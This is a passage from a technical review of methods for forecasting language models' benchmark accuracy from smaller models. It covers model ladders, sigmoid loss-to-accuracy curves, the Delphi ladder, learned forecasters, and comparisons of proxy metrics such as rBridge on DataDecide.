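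Ranking ten base models by the share of tasks each finished at least once almost perfectly predicted how their further-trained versions later ranked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The rank correlation was 0.988, the value that a single swap between neighbours would give. The method uses only one level of help, so it ranks models but does not predict their accuracy. It also gives little evidence of whether a model could have found the fault itself, because it tests whether the model can finish work that a stronger agent has nearly completed.

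### The need for verified solutions

Truncation and masking, like the teachers in the logit-mixing experiments, require a correct worked solution to every problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues used solutions from strong models for AIME and HLE, and checked the final answers. They kept only 176 of the 2,500 HLE questions, partly because they needed a correct solution to each one. As with trace scores, this requirement excludes questions that no available model can solve. They expect suitable benchmarks to become harder to build as models improve.

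PassUntil needs only a way to check answers, so it can cover problems that nobody has solved yet. But it quickly becomes too expensive on long tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. If 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeded, each success would cost $3 million to $5 million on average.

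## Turning a proxy score into a predicted accuracy

Hinted scores and success rates are already on the accuracy scale, but most proxy metrics are not. Suppose a small model's loss on the correct answers to MMLU has fallen from 1.1 to 0.9 bits per byte. To predict whether the large model will score 40% or 60%, the developer also needs to know what loss the large model will reach and what accuracy corresponds to that loss.

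The usual approach is to fit two curves, one for each of these unknowns. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) details the procedure and tests it on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Meta had already used a similar procedure to forecast Llama 3's score on ARC-Challenge.

### The two curves

The first curve predicts the task loss, which is the NLL of the correct answer given the question, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Bhagia and colleagues assume that task loss follows the same form as the Chinchilla formula for pretraining loss:

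task loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants fitted separately for each benchmark.

The second curve converts task loss into accuracy:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(task loss − L₀))) + b

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. In the simplest reading, b is the floor, close to the score from guessing, and a + b is the ceiling. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between them, where the curve is steepest. k sets the steepness and is negative because accuracy falls as loss rises. To make a forecast, the developer puts the target model's N and D into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second.

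For the first fit, Bhagia and colleagues use only the end of each small model's training run, which gives them 16 points to fit five constants. For the second, they use about 1,400 checkpoints from all stages of training, because checkpoints from models of every size fell on roughly the same sigmoid. This resembles the equal-loss assumption behind the emergence law, but the loss is measured on the benchmark's answers instead of ordinary text.

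They also smooth the checkpoint scores and drop the noisy first tenth of each run. Finally, they add an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy. Without it, the fit can be badly wrong on benchmarks where the small models have barely begun to improve.

### What a model ladder costs and how well it predicts

Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, which they take to be 20 tokens per parameter. The targets were two OLMo 2 models trained on the same data mixture, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens.

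The whole ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, less than 1% of the two targets' combined compute. Its largest run used about 1/80 of the 7B model's compute and 1/200 of the 13B model's. The formula also had to extrapolate to a higher ratio of data to model size, since the 7B target was trained on about 570 tokens per parameter and no ladder model was trained on more than 200.

| Benchmark | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual |
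|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 51.6% |
| HellaSwag | 82.5% | 81.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| PIQA | 81.2% | 82.0% | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| Social IQa | 58.7% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 61.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7% | 72.6% | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2% | 49.4% | 44.9% | 48.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6% | 84.6% | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5% | 61.9% | 52.7% | 63.8% |

On the first four benchmarks, the forecasts were within about 2 points. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points, and both ARC forecasts were far too low. The errors for the two targets are so similar that they hardly count as separate tests. The predicted gain from the 7B model to the 13B was off by at most about 2 points, even on ARC. This suggests that a ladder may be safer for comparing two planned runs than for predicting the score of either.

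The MMLU result probably makes the method look a little better than it is. Bhagia and colleagues also tried other intermediate measures, including loss on ordinary text and a loss that accounts for the wrong options. Some of these worked better on some benchmarks, but they chose the measure that best predicted these target models' MMLU scores because they cared most about MMLU. They also left out two benchmarks, BoolQ and Winogrande, on which accuracy did not rise steadily across the ladder.

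### How a small loss error grows

An error in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy most where the sigmoid is steep. Take an invented four-option benchmark with b = 25%, a = 75 points, L₀ = 1 and k = −8. Suppose the first curve overestimates the task loss by 5%, close to the average error for the 7B target.

| True task loss | Predicted task loss | True accuracy | Predicted accuracy | Error (points) |
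|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 1.68 | 25.6% | 25.3% | −0.3 |
| 1.20 | 1.26 | 37.6% | 33.3% | −4.3 |
| 1.00 | 1.05 | 62.5% | 55.1% | −7.4 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 87.4% | 83.7% | −3.7 |
| 0.60 | 0.63 | 97.1% | 96.3% | −0.8 |

The steepest slope is a × k/4, or 150 points of accuracy per unit of loss in this example. The same 5% error has little effect on the predicted accuracy of a model that scores near chance or near the benchmark's maximum. The effect is largest in between, where accuracy is improving quickly and a forecast would be most useful.

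Any error in the second curve adds to the error from the first. On ARC-Challenge, Bhagia and colleagues tested the sigmoid alone by giving it the 7B model's true task loss. The predicted accuracy was still 7.6% too low in relative terms, or about 4.7 points. The first curve had also overestimated the loss, and the two errors together came to 10.4 points.

On Social IQa, the two curves' errors partly cancelled. Given the true loss, the sigmoid's prediction for the 7B model was about 2.8 points too high. The first curve overestimated the loss, which pulled the final forecast down to 1.2 points below the true score. An accurate forecast therefore doesn't show that both curves are accurate, and their errors may not cancel if a developer reuses them on another model.

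A close fit to the small models does not guarantee an accurate prediction for the large ones. The first curve fit the losses of the small models in the ladder with an average error of 0.2% to 1.2%, depending on the benchmark, but its average error was 5.2% for the 7B target and 6.6% for the 13B.

### When every small model is at chance

The second step needs some small models whose accuracy has begun to rise above the floor. If none has, many different curves fit equally well. In the invented example, moving the midpoint L₀ from 1 to 0.8 lowers the predicted accuracy at a task loss of 1.5 from 26.3% to 25.3%. A test of 1,000 questions could not reliably detect that difference, because its standard error is about 1.4 points. But at a task loss of 0.9, the same change lowers the predicted accuracy from 77% to 48%.

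The artificial point at zero loss doesn't help distinguish the two curves, since both pass within a fraction of a percentage point of it. It fixes the top of the sigmoid but not the loss at which accuracy starts to rise.

Bhagia and colleagues avoided the problem by using the cloze format, in which their small models beat chance. They note that with lettered options, models need several billion parameters to do the task at all. Developers forecasting GSM8K or HumanEval have no easier format to switch to.

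### Delphi and its borrowed curve

The developers of the Delphi ladder, which was built for longer extrapolations, ran into this problem. Marin, an open project for training language models, released the ladder in 2026. The model description *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* divides Delphi into a recipe that turns a compute budget into a model configuration, a suite of models trained with that recipe, and a scaling law that uses the small models to predict the large ones.

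At each of the smaller compute budgets, Marin trained models of several sizes with the same total compute, so larger models saw fewer tokens. One model with 6.7 billion parameters saw only 7 billion tokens. The scaling law extrapolates from the model size that has the lowest loss at each budget. Marin held out models at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs to test the law.

The largest model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on about 600 billion tokens. Marin registered a forecast of its final loss in advance, using 300 times less compute than the run itself, and the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss. With the compute exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, a 0.2% difference in loss corresponds to only about 4% more or less compute. Because Marin registered the forecast beforehand, it could not choose the method after seeing the result.

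Marin used a two-step procedure to forecast MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K as well. The first step uses the Delphi models to predict a continuous score. For MMLU, which is multiple-choice, this score is the log-probability of the options, and for HumanEval and GSM8K it is the loss per byte on the reference answer. The second step uses a sigmoid to convert the score into accuracy. The Delphi models' accuracy stays near chance below about 10^21 FLOPs, so Marin fitted the sigmoid to models from other developers.

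The borrowed sigmoid is accurate only if Delphi and the outside models reach the same accuracy at the same continuous score. That is uncertain for GSM8K, because newer models have probably been trained on similar problems, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues concluded. This training may raise accuracy by more than we would expect from the drop in loss on reference solutions. If so, a curve fitted to those models would overestimate the accuracy of a base model that had less of it.

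The 0.2% error is for the final training loss and doesn't cover the loss on GSM8K solutions or the conversion into accuracy. The largest Delphi model solved 25.9% of GSM8K problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast that score to within 3 percentage points by logit mixing. This method used an outside model as the teacher but didn't need a curve fitted to other developers' models.

### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

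If each step adds its own error, a developer might prefer to skip the loss altogether. Krajewski and colleagues argue for this in their 2025 study. They fit accuracy directly to training compute C, with the same kind of formula that PassUntil uses for success rates:

−log(accuracy) = A/C^α

The study first considered a plain power law for accuracy, which always flattens as compute grows, whereas the growth of real scores often speeds up before it slows down. A power law for the logarithm of accuracy can fit both phases. If accuracy is 10% at one compute budget and 25% at ten times that budget, the formula predicts about 40% after a further 6.7-fold increase in compute, the longest extrapolation in the study.

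On multiple-choice benchmarks, the formula applies to the rescaled accuracy. With four options, guessing scores about 25%, so a score of 40% becomes (40 − 25)/75, or 20%. Krajewski and colleagues measured the guessing score by training ten tiny models instead of assuming it was exactly 25%.

The simple formula holds for a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, which was 20 in the main experiments. For other ratios, the right-hand side becomes A/N^α + B/D^β. This is the Chinchilla formula without the floor E, which is dropped on the assumption that a model with unlimited compute would answer everything correctly. On held-out runs, which had either the largest budgets or 160 tokens per parameter, the average error was 1.8 percentage points.

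Krajewski and colleagues also compared the simple law with a more flexible one that allows the trend to bend once. Each was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks. The simple law had a slightly lower average error, 2.0 points versus 2.5, so the extra flexibility gave no clear benefit.

Krajewski and colleagues found that the direct law extrapolated better than a two-step procedure on their own models. Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite on MMLU and HellaSwag. Part of the disagreement may come from how far each group extrapolated. Krajewski and colleagues predicted at most 6.7 times beyond their fitted runs, while Bhagia and colleagues' OLMo 2 targets used 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest ladder model. Recent accuracy scores may be enough to extrapolate a short distance, but over a longer one the developer depends more on small models whose loss is informative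 even though their accuracy is not.

The direct law cannot replace the borrowed curve in Delphi because it requires runs that score clearly above chance, and the smaller Delphi models do not reach that level on GSM8K.

The compute a series of models needs before its accuracy rises above the floor depends heavily on the training data. Krajewski and colleagues reported a GSM8K prediction error of 5.6 points, or 9.7% in relative terms, which implies that their held-out models solved roughly 58% of the problems. Those models used at most about 4 × 10^22 FLOPs, less than half the compute of the Delphi model that solved 25.9%. Krajewski and colleagues had drawn 10% of their training tokens from a dataset of mathematical reasoning. The evaluations may have differed in other ways, but a curve of accuracy against compute from one series would be badly wrong for the other.

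### Learning the curve from past training runs

The formulas above all assume a particular curve shape. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to predict how accuracy changes during training. They trained it on about 9,500 accuracy curves, which came from evaluating 144 runs in the DataDecide collection on 66 tasks each.

NeuNeu predicts a range of likely accuracies at a chosen later point. Its inputs are the accuracies measured so far, the compute used between those measurements, and the probabilities that the language model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. Hu, Pan and colleagues use each token's probability instead of the average loss because two models with the same average loss may differ in which tokens they predict well.

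In the tests, NeuNeu predicted the rest of a new run from its first 20%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a sigmoid that maps average loss to accuracy. The sigmoid had an advantage because Hu, Pan and colleagues gave it the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. NeuNeu's prediction ranges were also reasonably accurate, since those meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%.

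About four-fifths of NeuNeu's improvement over the sigmoid seems to come from using the run's past accuracies. On ten standard benchmarks, the average error was 3.6 points for the sigmoid, 1.8 for NeuNeu, and 2.1 for a version of NeuNeu that used only past accuracies, without token probabilities.

NeuNeu needs the first fifth of a large run, so it is of limited use in deciding whether to start one. It may help a developer decide whether to continue. It would probably help less on a benchmark where the model is still at chance after 20% of training, because the history would be flat.

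The results for the sigmoid are also relevant to the borrowed curve in Delphi. Hu, Pan and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to DataDecide models, then applied it to Pythia and to OLMo-Hybrid, which is not a pure transformer. Even with the true loss supplied, its error was about four times as large as on DataDecide runs that differed only in their random seed. Knowing a model's exact loss therefore does not guarantee an accurate prediction if the conversion was fitted to different models. Marin's sigmoid may transfer better because it starts from benchmark scores rather than average loss on web text.

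*Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) tests a forecaster that needs no training on language-model data. The forecaster, TabPFN, is an existing network that makes predictions from tables, in this case a table of past runs with their settings and results. From DataDecide's smaller models, it predicted the average score of the 750M and 1B models on ten benchmarks with an error of 1.62 points, compared with 3.40 for XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data. TabPFN was given no data from the target runs, so this is closer to the problem a ladder addresses, but the increase in size is small and TabPFN underestimated the best 1B models.

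Li and Liu also froze their predictions on 25 August 2026 for a Marin model with 535 billion parameters that was still in the first 4% of its training. Over the next 14 checkpoints, their average error in loss was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for Marin's own scaling law, which was fitted to four smaller runs. Their advantage again depended on early measurements from the large run. Without those measurements, TabPFN's error was 0.079, worse than that of Marin's law.

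### Pooling public models

A developer who can't afford to train a ladder can use models that others have trained. But developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so a plot of accuracy against compute for all public models is very scattered.

Observational scaling laws get around this by using compute to predict a few general measures of ability, then using those measures to predict the score of interest. The forecaster collects many models' results on standard benchmarks and summarises each model's results in two or three numbers, which might roughly reflect general knowledge, mathematics and coding. Within a family such as Llama 2, these numbers rise fairly steadily with the logarithm of compute. Models from different families with similar numbers tend to do similarly well on a new, harder task, even if one needed much more compute to reach those numbers.

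Suppose a 13B model from one family and a 70B model from another have the same summary scores, and both solve 15% of a new test. The forecaster uses both families to fit one curve that predicts accuracy on the new test from summary scores. For each family, they also fit a separate line that predicts summary scores from compute. To predict the accuracy of a larger model in the first family, they extend that family's line to the model's compute, then use the shared curve to convert the resulting summary scores into accuracy.

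Using public models requires no new training runs, and the pool usually includes models that score well above chance. Marin describes the Delphi forecasts as combining the two approaches, using its own ladder to predict the proxy score from compute and the public models to convert that score into accuracy.

Public models, however, are far from a random sample. Many are variants of the same few base models, and developers tune them for popular benchmarks. This tuning could make the summary scores overstate how well the models perform on an unfamiliar task. The method also helps little with an ability that no public model has, because there is nothing to fit the shared curve to.

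### How often the fits fail

Most of the successes above come from benchmarks that the researchers chose because they seemed predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes with pretraining loss, and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases.

A linear law here means that the scores follow a straight line after a suitable transformation. A benchmark that doesn't fit a linear law may still be predictable, because it might follow some other smooth curve. In other cases, the trend changes. Accuracy may stay flat and then rise, get worse as models improve, or get worse and then recover. A formula fitted before such a change can't predict what comes after it.

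Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. Winogrande, one of the two benchmarks that Bhagia and colleagues dropped, may be an example. It did not improve steadily on their ladder, yet Krajewski and colleagues, who used different data and included larger models in the fit, predicted accuracy on it to within 1.2 points. Whether a task "scales" therefore depends partly on the experiment, so a developer can't simply look up which benchmarks can be forecast reliably.

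One practical check is to hold back the largest of the small models and predict its result from the others. A large error shows that the trend is unreliable, but a small error is weaker evidence that it is reliable, since the trend may still change at a scale beyond the small models.

### Badly tuned small models

Some predictions fail at the first step because the small models perform worse than they should. Lourie and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for pretraining loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. They varied how many combinations of hyperparameters, such as learning rate and batch size, they tried at each model size.

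| Combinations tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate reliably |
| 64 | Clearly visible, but extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | Accurate |

Small models are much more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a researcher tries four combinations at random, the chance that at least one is that good is about 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. With 16 tries, the chances are about 73% and more than 99%.

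Poor tuning adds noise and can also bias the forecast. If the smallest models fall further short of their best loss than the larger ones do, the measured curve will be steeper than the true one, and extrapolating from it will overestimate the improvement.

Other choices mattered less. All six definitions of parameter count that Lourie and colleagues tried gave a reasonable law, although researchers have argued at length about which to use. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training made more difference, cutting the squared error on the test model by 98%, but a rough law was visible even without it.

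The search takes little compute because the models are so small. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one GPU. Larger projects choose their settings differently. Bhagia and colleagues used an existing formula to calculate their ladder's settings from those of the 7B target. According to Li and Liu, Marin ran a sweep of 3,737 small runs for Delphi, whose recipe adjusts the learning rate to the length of each run.

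Good tuning reveals the loss curve, but Lourie and colleagues caution that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate it. They recommend using small experiments mainly to understand how a design choice behaves as models grow. Their advice covers only changes to the model, and they expect that comparing training data will need different techniques.

### What post-training adds

Every forecast so far is for a base model, one that has only been pretrained. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. This post-training can change its scores a great deal, so an accurate forecast for the base model may be of little use in predicting the final product's scores.

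Zhang and colleagues estimate the accuracy attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected scores for about 7,000 models, most post-trained by many different developers, and estimated the 98th percentile of accuracy at each level of compute. They call this percentile the capability boundary and model it as a sigmoid function of log compute.

To fit a percentile instead of an average, the loss function penalises errors unequally. A model that scores above the curve adds about 49 times as much to the loss as one that scores the same distance below it, so the best fit leaves roughly 2% of models above the curve. Using the highest score at each level would be simpler, but a single mislabelled or contaminated result could then move the whole curve.

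For a pretraining budget of 10^24 FLOPs, the boundary was as follows.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Difficult tasks from BIG-Bench | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest competition problems in MATH | 54% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% |
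| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42% |

These scores come from the best post-training, so a typical team should expect lower ones. Base models are already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but not on MATH or IFEval. A ladder of base models would therefore predict the final score reasonably well on MMLU-Pro but seriously underestimate it on MATH and IFEval.

The boundary also moves as post-training improves. Zhang and colleagues fitted it to models from one period and checked what share of the next period's models scored above it. For BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%. On MATH Level 5, newer models scored above the old boundary too often, because developers were getting more mathematical ability out of the same pretraining compute. These checks covered only compute budgets that appeared in both periods, so they don't test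 how well the boundary extrapolates to larger models.

A safety team may care more about the boundary than the average, since it wants to know what a capable user could get out of a model. For an ability that behaves like competition mathematics, a boundary fitted to today's models will be too low for next year's, even if they are no larger. A developer could reduce the uncertainty by post-training every model in the ladder with the planned recipe and fitting the second curve to those scores. That would predict what that recipe achieves at a larger scale, but not what a better recipe could do with the same base model.

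## How the methods compare on the same tests

The forecasting errors reported so far are hard to compare because each group chose its own models, benchmarks and extrapolation distance. Only Koh and colleagues have compared most of the main methods directly. They tested rBridge against six alternatives on the same checkpoints, but left out repeated sampling and partial hints. Other studies compare how well some of the methods rank training datasets or finished models, and the order of the methods is different on those tasks.

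### Seven proxy metrics on the same checkpoints

Koh and colleagues used a 1B proxy model and two target models, 13B and 32B, all trained on the same data. They paired the proxy with each target at 15 checkpoints, from 250 billion to 3,750 billion tokens. For each benchmark and proxy metric, they fitted a curve that converts the proxy's score into the target's accuracy at the same checkpoint. They tried linear, quadratic, exponential and logarithmic curves and kept whichever fitted best.

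They fitted each curve to four-fifths of the pairs, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every pair had been held out. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the target's accuracy that the curve explains on the pairs used to fit it. The error is the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy on the held-out pairs.

| Proxy metric on the 1B model | R², 13B target | Error, 13B target (points) | Error, 32B target (points) |
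|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or pass@1 | 0.304 | 3.7 | 19.8 |
| iSFT | 0.290 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Token edit distance | 0.375 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.194 | 302.6 | 21.8 |
| NLL of the benchmark's own reference | 0.485 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| NLL of the trace, equal weights | 0.867 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| rBridge | 0.874 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

On benchmarks that don't list options, the probability of the correct answer is the vocabulary probability. The iSFT averages cover only four of the six benchmarks, because MMLU-Pro and HumanEval have no training set to fine-tune on.

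The two metrics based on a strong model's reasoning perform far better than the others. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the reasoning trace and very little from the weights, although Koh and colleagues conclude that every component of rBridge is valuable.

The metric also mattered more than the size of the proxy. Accuracy on proxies with 7 and 13 billion parameters gave worse forecasts than rBridge did on the 1-billion-parameter proxy.

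### Averages dominated by one bad fit

The average error of 302.6 percentage points is possible only because none of the four curves has to stay between 0% and 100%, as accuracy does. On CommonsenseQA, the average error for the probability of the correct answer was 1,697 points, so at least one curve must have risen or fallen steeply between the fitted pairs and the held-out ones. Limiting every forecast to between 0% and 100% would have prevented errors this large. The median over the benchmarks is a fairer summary.

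| Proxy metric | Average error, 13B target (points) | Median over benchmarks (points) | Largest error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or pass@1 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 7.3 (ARC-Challenge) |
| iSFT | 5.1 | 5.4 | 8.8 (ARC-Challenge) |
| Token edit distance | 3.4 | 2.7 | 6.2 (ARC-Challenge) |
| Probability of the correct answer | 302.6 | 15.0 | 1,697 (CommonsenseQA) |
| NLL of the benchmark's own reference | 5.2 | 4.3 | 12.6 (MMLU-Pro) |
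| NLL of the trace, equal weights | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 (CommonsenseQA) |
| rBridge | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.2 (CommonsenseQA) |

The probability of the correct answer is still the worst metric. Without CommonsenseQA, its average error would be about 24 points, mostly because of an 84-point error on GSM8K. One benchmark also accounts for most of accuracy's average error on the 32B target, which is 19.8 points but would be 4.1 without the 98-point error on MATH500.

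Token edit distance performs better than its reputation suggests, with the lowest median error of any metric that doesn't use a trace. But an error can be small because the target's accuracy hardly changed. On HumanEval, token edit distance explained only 6% of the variation in the 13B model's score, yet its error was 2.4 points, not much worse than rBridge's 2.0.

### Why iSFT did badly

Fine-tuning each checkpoint before testing it (iSFT) gave worse forecasts than testing it as is. On the four benchmarks where both methods were possible, the average error for the 13B target was 5.1 points with iSFT and 4.4 with ordinary accuracy.

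Fine-tuning the proxy didn't help even when the target was fine-tuned too, even though the two then go through similar training. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned the 13B checkpoints for one pass over the task data, and the errors were 5.3 points for iSFT and 4.4 for accuracy.

These results are little evidence for or against the emergence law of Snell and colleagues, which extrapolates from many amounts of fine-tuning data instead of just one. A 1B model may also be too weak for the method, since even some of their 3B checkpoints stayed at the floor on GSM8K after fine-tuning. iSFT also still measures accuracy, so its scores remain noisy on a small test even if fine-tuning raises them a little.

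### Interpolating within one training run

The test is easier than a real forecast because a held-out checkpoint usually lies between two others from the same run, so the curve mostly interpolates. The developer also needs the accuracy of an existing large model to fit the curve.

Any score that changes smoothly during training has an advantage on such a test. The larger models' accuracy rises fairly steadily with the number of tokens, so a curve based only on the token count might also have done well. Koh and colleagues did not include that baseline. Their results show that the trace score is much less noisy than the alternatives, which is a real advantage, but they don't show how much it adds to a prediction based on the token count alone. The trial on a second pretraining dataset is better evidence of what the score adds, because both models in that trial had trained on the same number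 of tokens.

Koh and colleagues propose using their method to predict, for example, whether extending a run from 3 trillion to 3.5 trillion tokens is worth the money. Testing this would mean fitting the curve only to early checkpoints and predicting later ones. Patel and colleagues did this within a single 7B run, and their trace statistics predicted later checkpoints better than a curve based on training steps.

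### Likelihood on solutions without a known target

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried a harder version of the task on the Delphi models. As a baseline for their hints, they measured each model's loss per byte on GSM8K's own worked solutions. They then applied Marin's two-step procedure, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. This loss resembles the unweighted trace score, except that the text comes from the benchmark instead of a strong model.

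When fitted only to the small Delphi models, the procedure predicted almost no improvement at any scale, because every small model scored near zero and there was no trend for the second curve to fit. Its error for the largest model was between 16 and 24 percentage points, regardless of the number of models included.

Van Adrichem and colleagues then added eleven stronger models from other developers to the second fit. That fixed the conversion from loss to accuracy, but the forecasts were still poor when the largest fitted Delphi model was far below the target. The target lies near the steepest part of the sigmoid, where errors in the predicted loss change the predicted accuracy most.

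Forecasts with hints did better on this ladder, especially when logit mixing could use several random seeds for each small model.

The comparison with 13B and 32B targets avoided the conversion problem, because the targets' accuracies were already known.

### DataDecide and the ranking of datasets

A developer choosing training data only needs to rank the candidates, so the conversion to accuracy doesn't matter. Magnusson and colleagues built DataDecide to test such choices. It contains 1,050 models with 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, including three random seeds for each combination of size and dataset. The 25 datasets include C4, Dolma and FineWeb, as well as versions with different filtering, mixing and deduplication. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter, and the whole project took about 820,000 H100 GPU hours.

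The 1B models' average accuracy over three seeds determines the correct order. Decision accuracy is again the share of pairs in the right order. The main benchmarks are ten multiple-choice tests in the cloze format.

Magnusson and colleagues found that correct probability and total probability, the scores that suit very small proxies, gave decision accuracy above 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two code benchmarks with 0.01% of the target's compute. That is roughly the compute needed to train a 10-million-parameter model on a billion tokens.

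These two scores lose their advantage as the proxies grow. On several benchmarks, they were about as good with tiny models as with much larger ones, while accuracy started near 50% decision accuracy and caught up. Once the proxy used more than about a tenth of the target's compute, accuracy, the margin and the normalised probability, which all penalise probability on wrong options, tended to overtake the two scores, whose decision accuracy sometimes fell.

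Benchmarks also differ greatly in how easy they are to predict. ARC-Easy gave useful rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, whereas rankings from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were barely better than guessing until the proxy used nearly as much compute as the target. Magnusson and colleagues explain much of this by comparing the spread of scores between datasets with the noise between random seeds. Suppose two datasets truly differ by one point and each run's score has a standard deviation of one point. A single run on each will put them in the right order about 76% of the time. If the true difference is two points, this rises to 92%. A better proxy metric can help by widening the spread or reducing the noise.

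### Savings of 100 and 10,000 times

Koh and colleagues used DataDecide to test rBridge on proxies with 3.7 to 97.9 million parameters, and rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8%. The other five metrics, which included accuracy and the probability of the correct option, needed 100 to 733 times as much compute as rBridge to reach a given decision accuracy.

The smallest proxy in this test had 3.7 million parameters and was trained on 87 million tokens, which takes about 2 × 10^15 operations, or three millionths of the target's compute. At that size, ordinary accuracy and the normalised probability ranked the datasets no better than chance, while rBridge's decision accuracy was up to 27% higher than the other metrics'.

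Patel and colleagues report a larger reduction in compute on the same models. Their best statistic was the share of the solution's tokens that appear among the proxy's five most probable choices, with more weight on common tokens. Its decision accuracy was above 85% with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Ranking by benchmark accuracy took more than a tenth of the target's compute to do as well, hence their factor of 10,000.

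The two savings have different baselines, so dividing one by the other would be a mistake.

| | rBridge | Best statistic of Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reported saving | At least 100 times | About 10,000 times |
| Compared with | The best of five standard metrics | Accuracy alone |
| Benchmarks | ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA | Average of ten |
| Author of the solutions | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |

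Patel and colleagues also compared the two methods directly, using their own version of rBridge, and their statistic beat it at almost every budget. But they chose the best of 80 statistics after seeing the results, and a statistic chosen this way will usually look somewhat better than it would on new datasets. They could have estimated the difference by choosing the statistic on half of the benchmarks and testing it on the other half.

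Neither result is about difficult reasoning. Koh and colleagues left MATH500 and MMLU-Pro out of the ranking test because scores at this scale are too noisy. Patel and colleagues describe their ten benchmarks as non-reasoning tasks and know of no comparable collection of models for reasoning benchmarks. The target is also a 1B model, which most developers would consider a proxy. These tests can't detect whether two datasets swap ranks between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters.

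Koh and colleagues suggest using the method in two stages. The developer ranks all N candidate datasets with models under 100 million parameters, keeps the best k, and trains 1B proxies on those to predict the target's accuracy. One full-size run is also needed to fit the curve. If C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two kinds of proxy and C is the cost of the target, the total is

N·C₁ + k·C₂ + C

instead of N·C. With 25 datasets, 5 survivors, proxies of 0.1B and 1B, a 32B target and costs proportional to model size, the saving is about twentyfold.

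Nobody has tested the full procedure. It assumes that a dataset that is good for mathematics will also look good on easier benchmarks such as ARC. Evidence for this is mixed even in the same paper, where predicting the ranking on one benchmark from results on another was noisy and, on average, less accurate than using the same benchmark for both.

### Ranking models from different developers

All these tests keep the training recipe fixed except for the data or the number of tokens. Trace scores did much worse when Patel and colleagues used them to rank 18 finished reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, from six families. The benchmarks were competition mathematics (AIME and HMMT), competition programming (USACO), and difficult questions in science and other academic subjects (GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA). The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the models'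 true accuracy.

| Benchmark | Loss on web text | rBridge | Best single statistic | Linear combination of all 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| HMMT | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| USACO | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| GPQA | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Mean | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

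rBridge, the best method in the comparison within one training run, was no better here than loss on ordinary web text. It was weakest on the two mathematics competitions. Its inventors never proposed it for this purpose, and there are reasons to expect trouble. Models from different developers split text into different numbers of tokens. If two models give a solution the same total NLL of 100 nats, but one reads it as 50 tokens and the other as 40, their averages are 2.0 and 2.5 nats. Differences in style, already a risk when comparing datasets, are also larger between models that different developers have trained further.

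The combination beats rBridge partly because Patel and colleagues fitted it to known accuracies, whereas rBridge and the loss involve no fitting. In each trial, they fitted the combination on four benchmarks and about 11 of the 18 models, then tested it on the other two benchmarks with all 18 models. They had therefore already used most of the tested models to set the weights.

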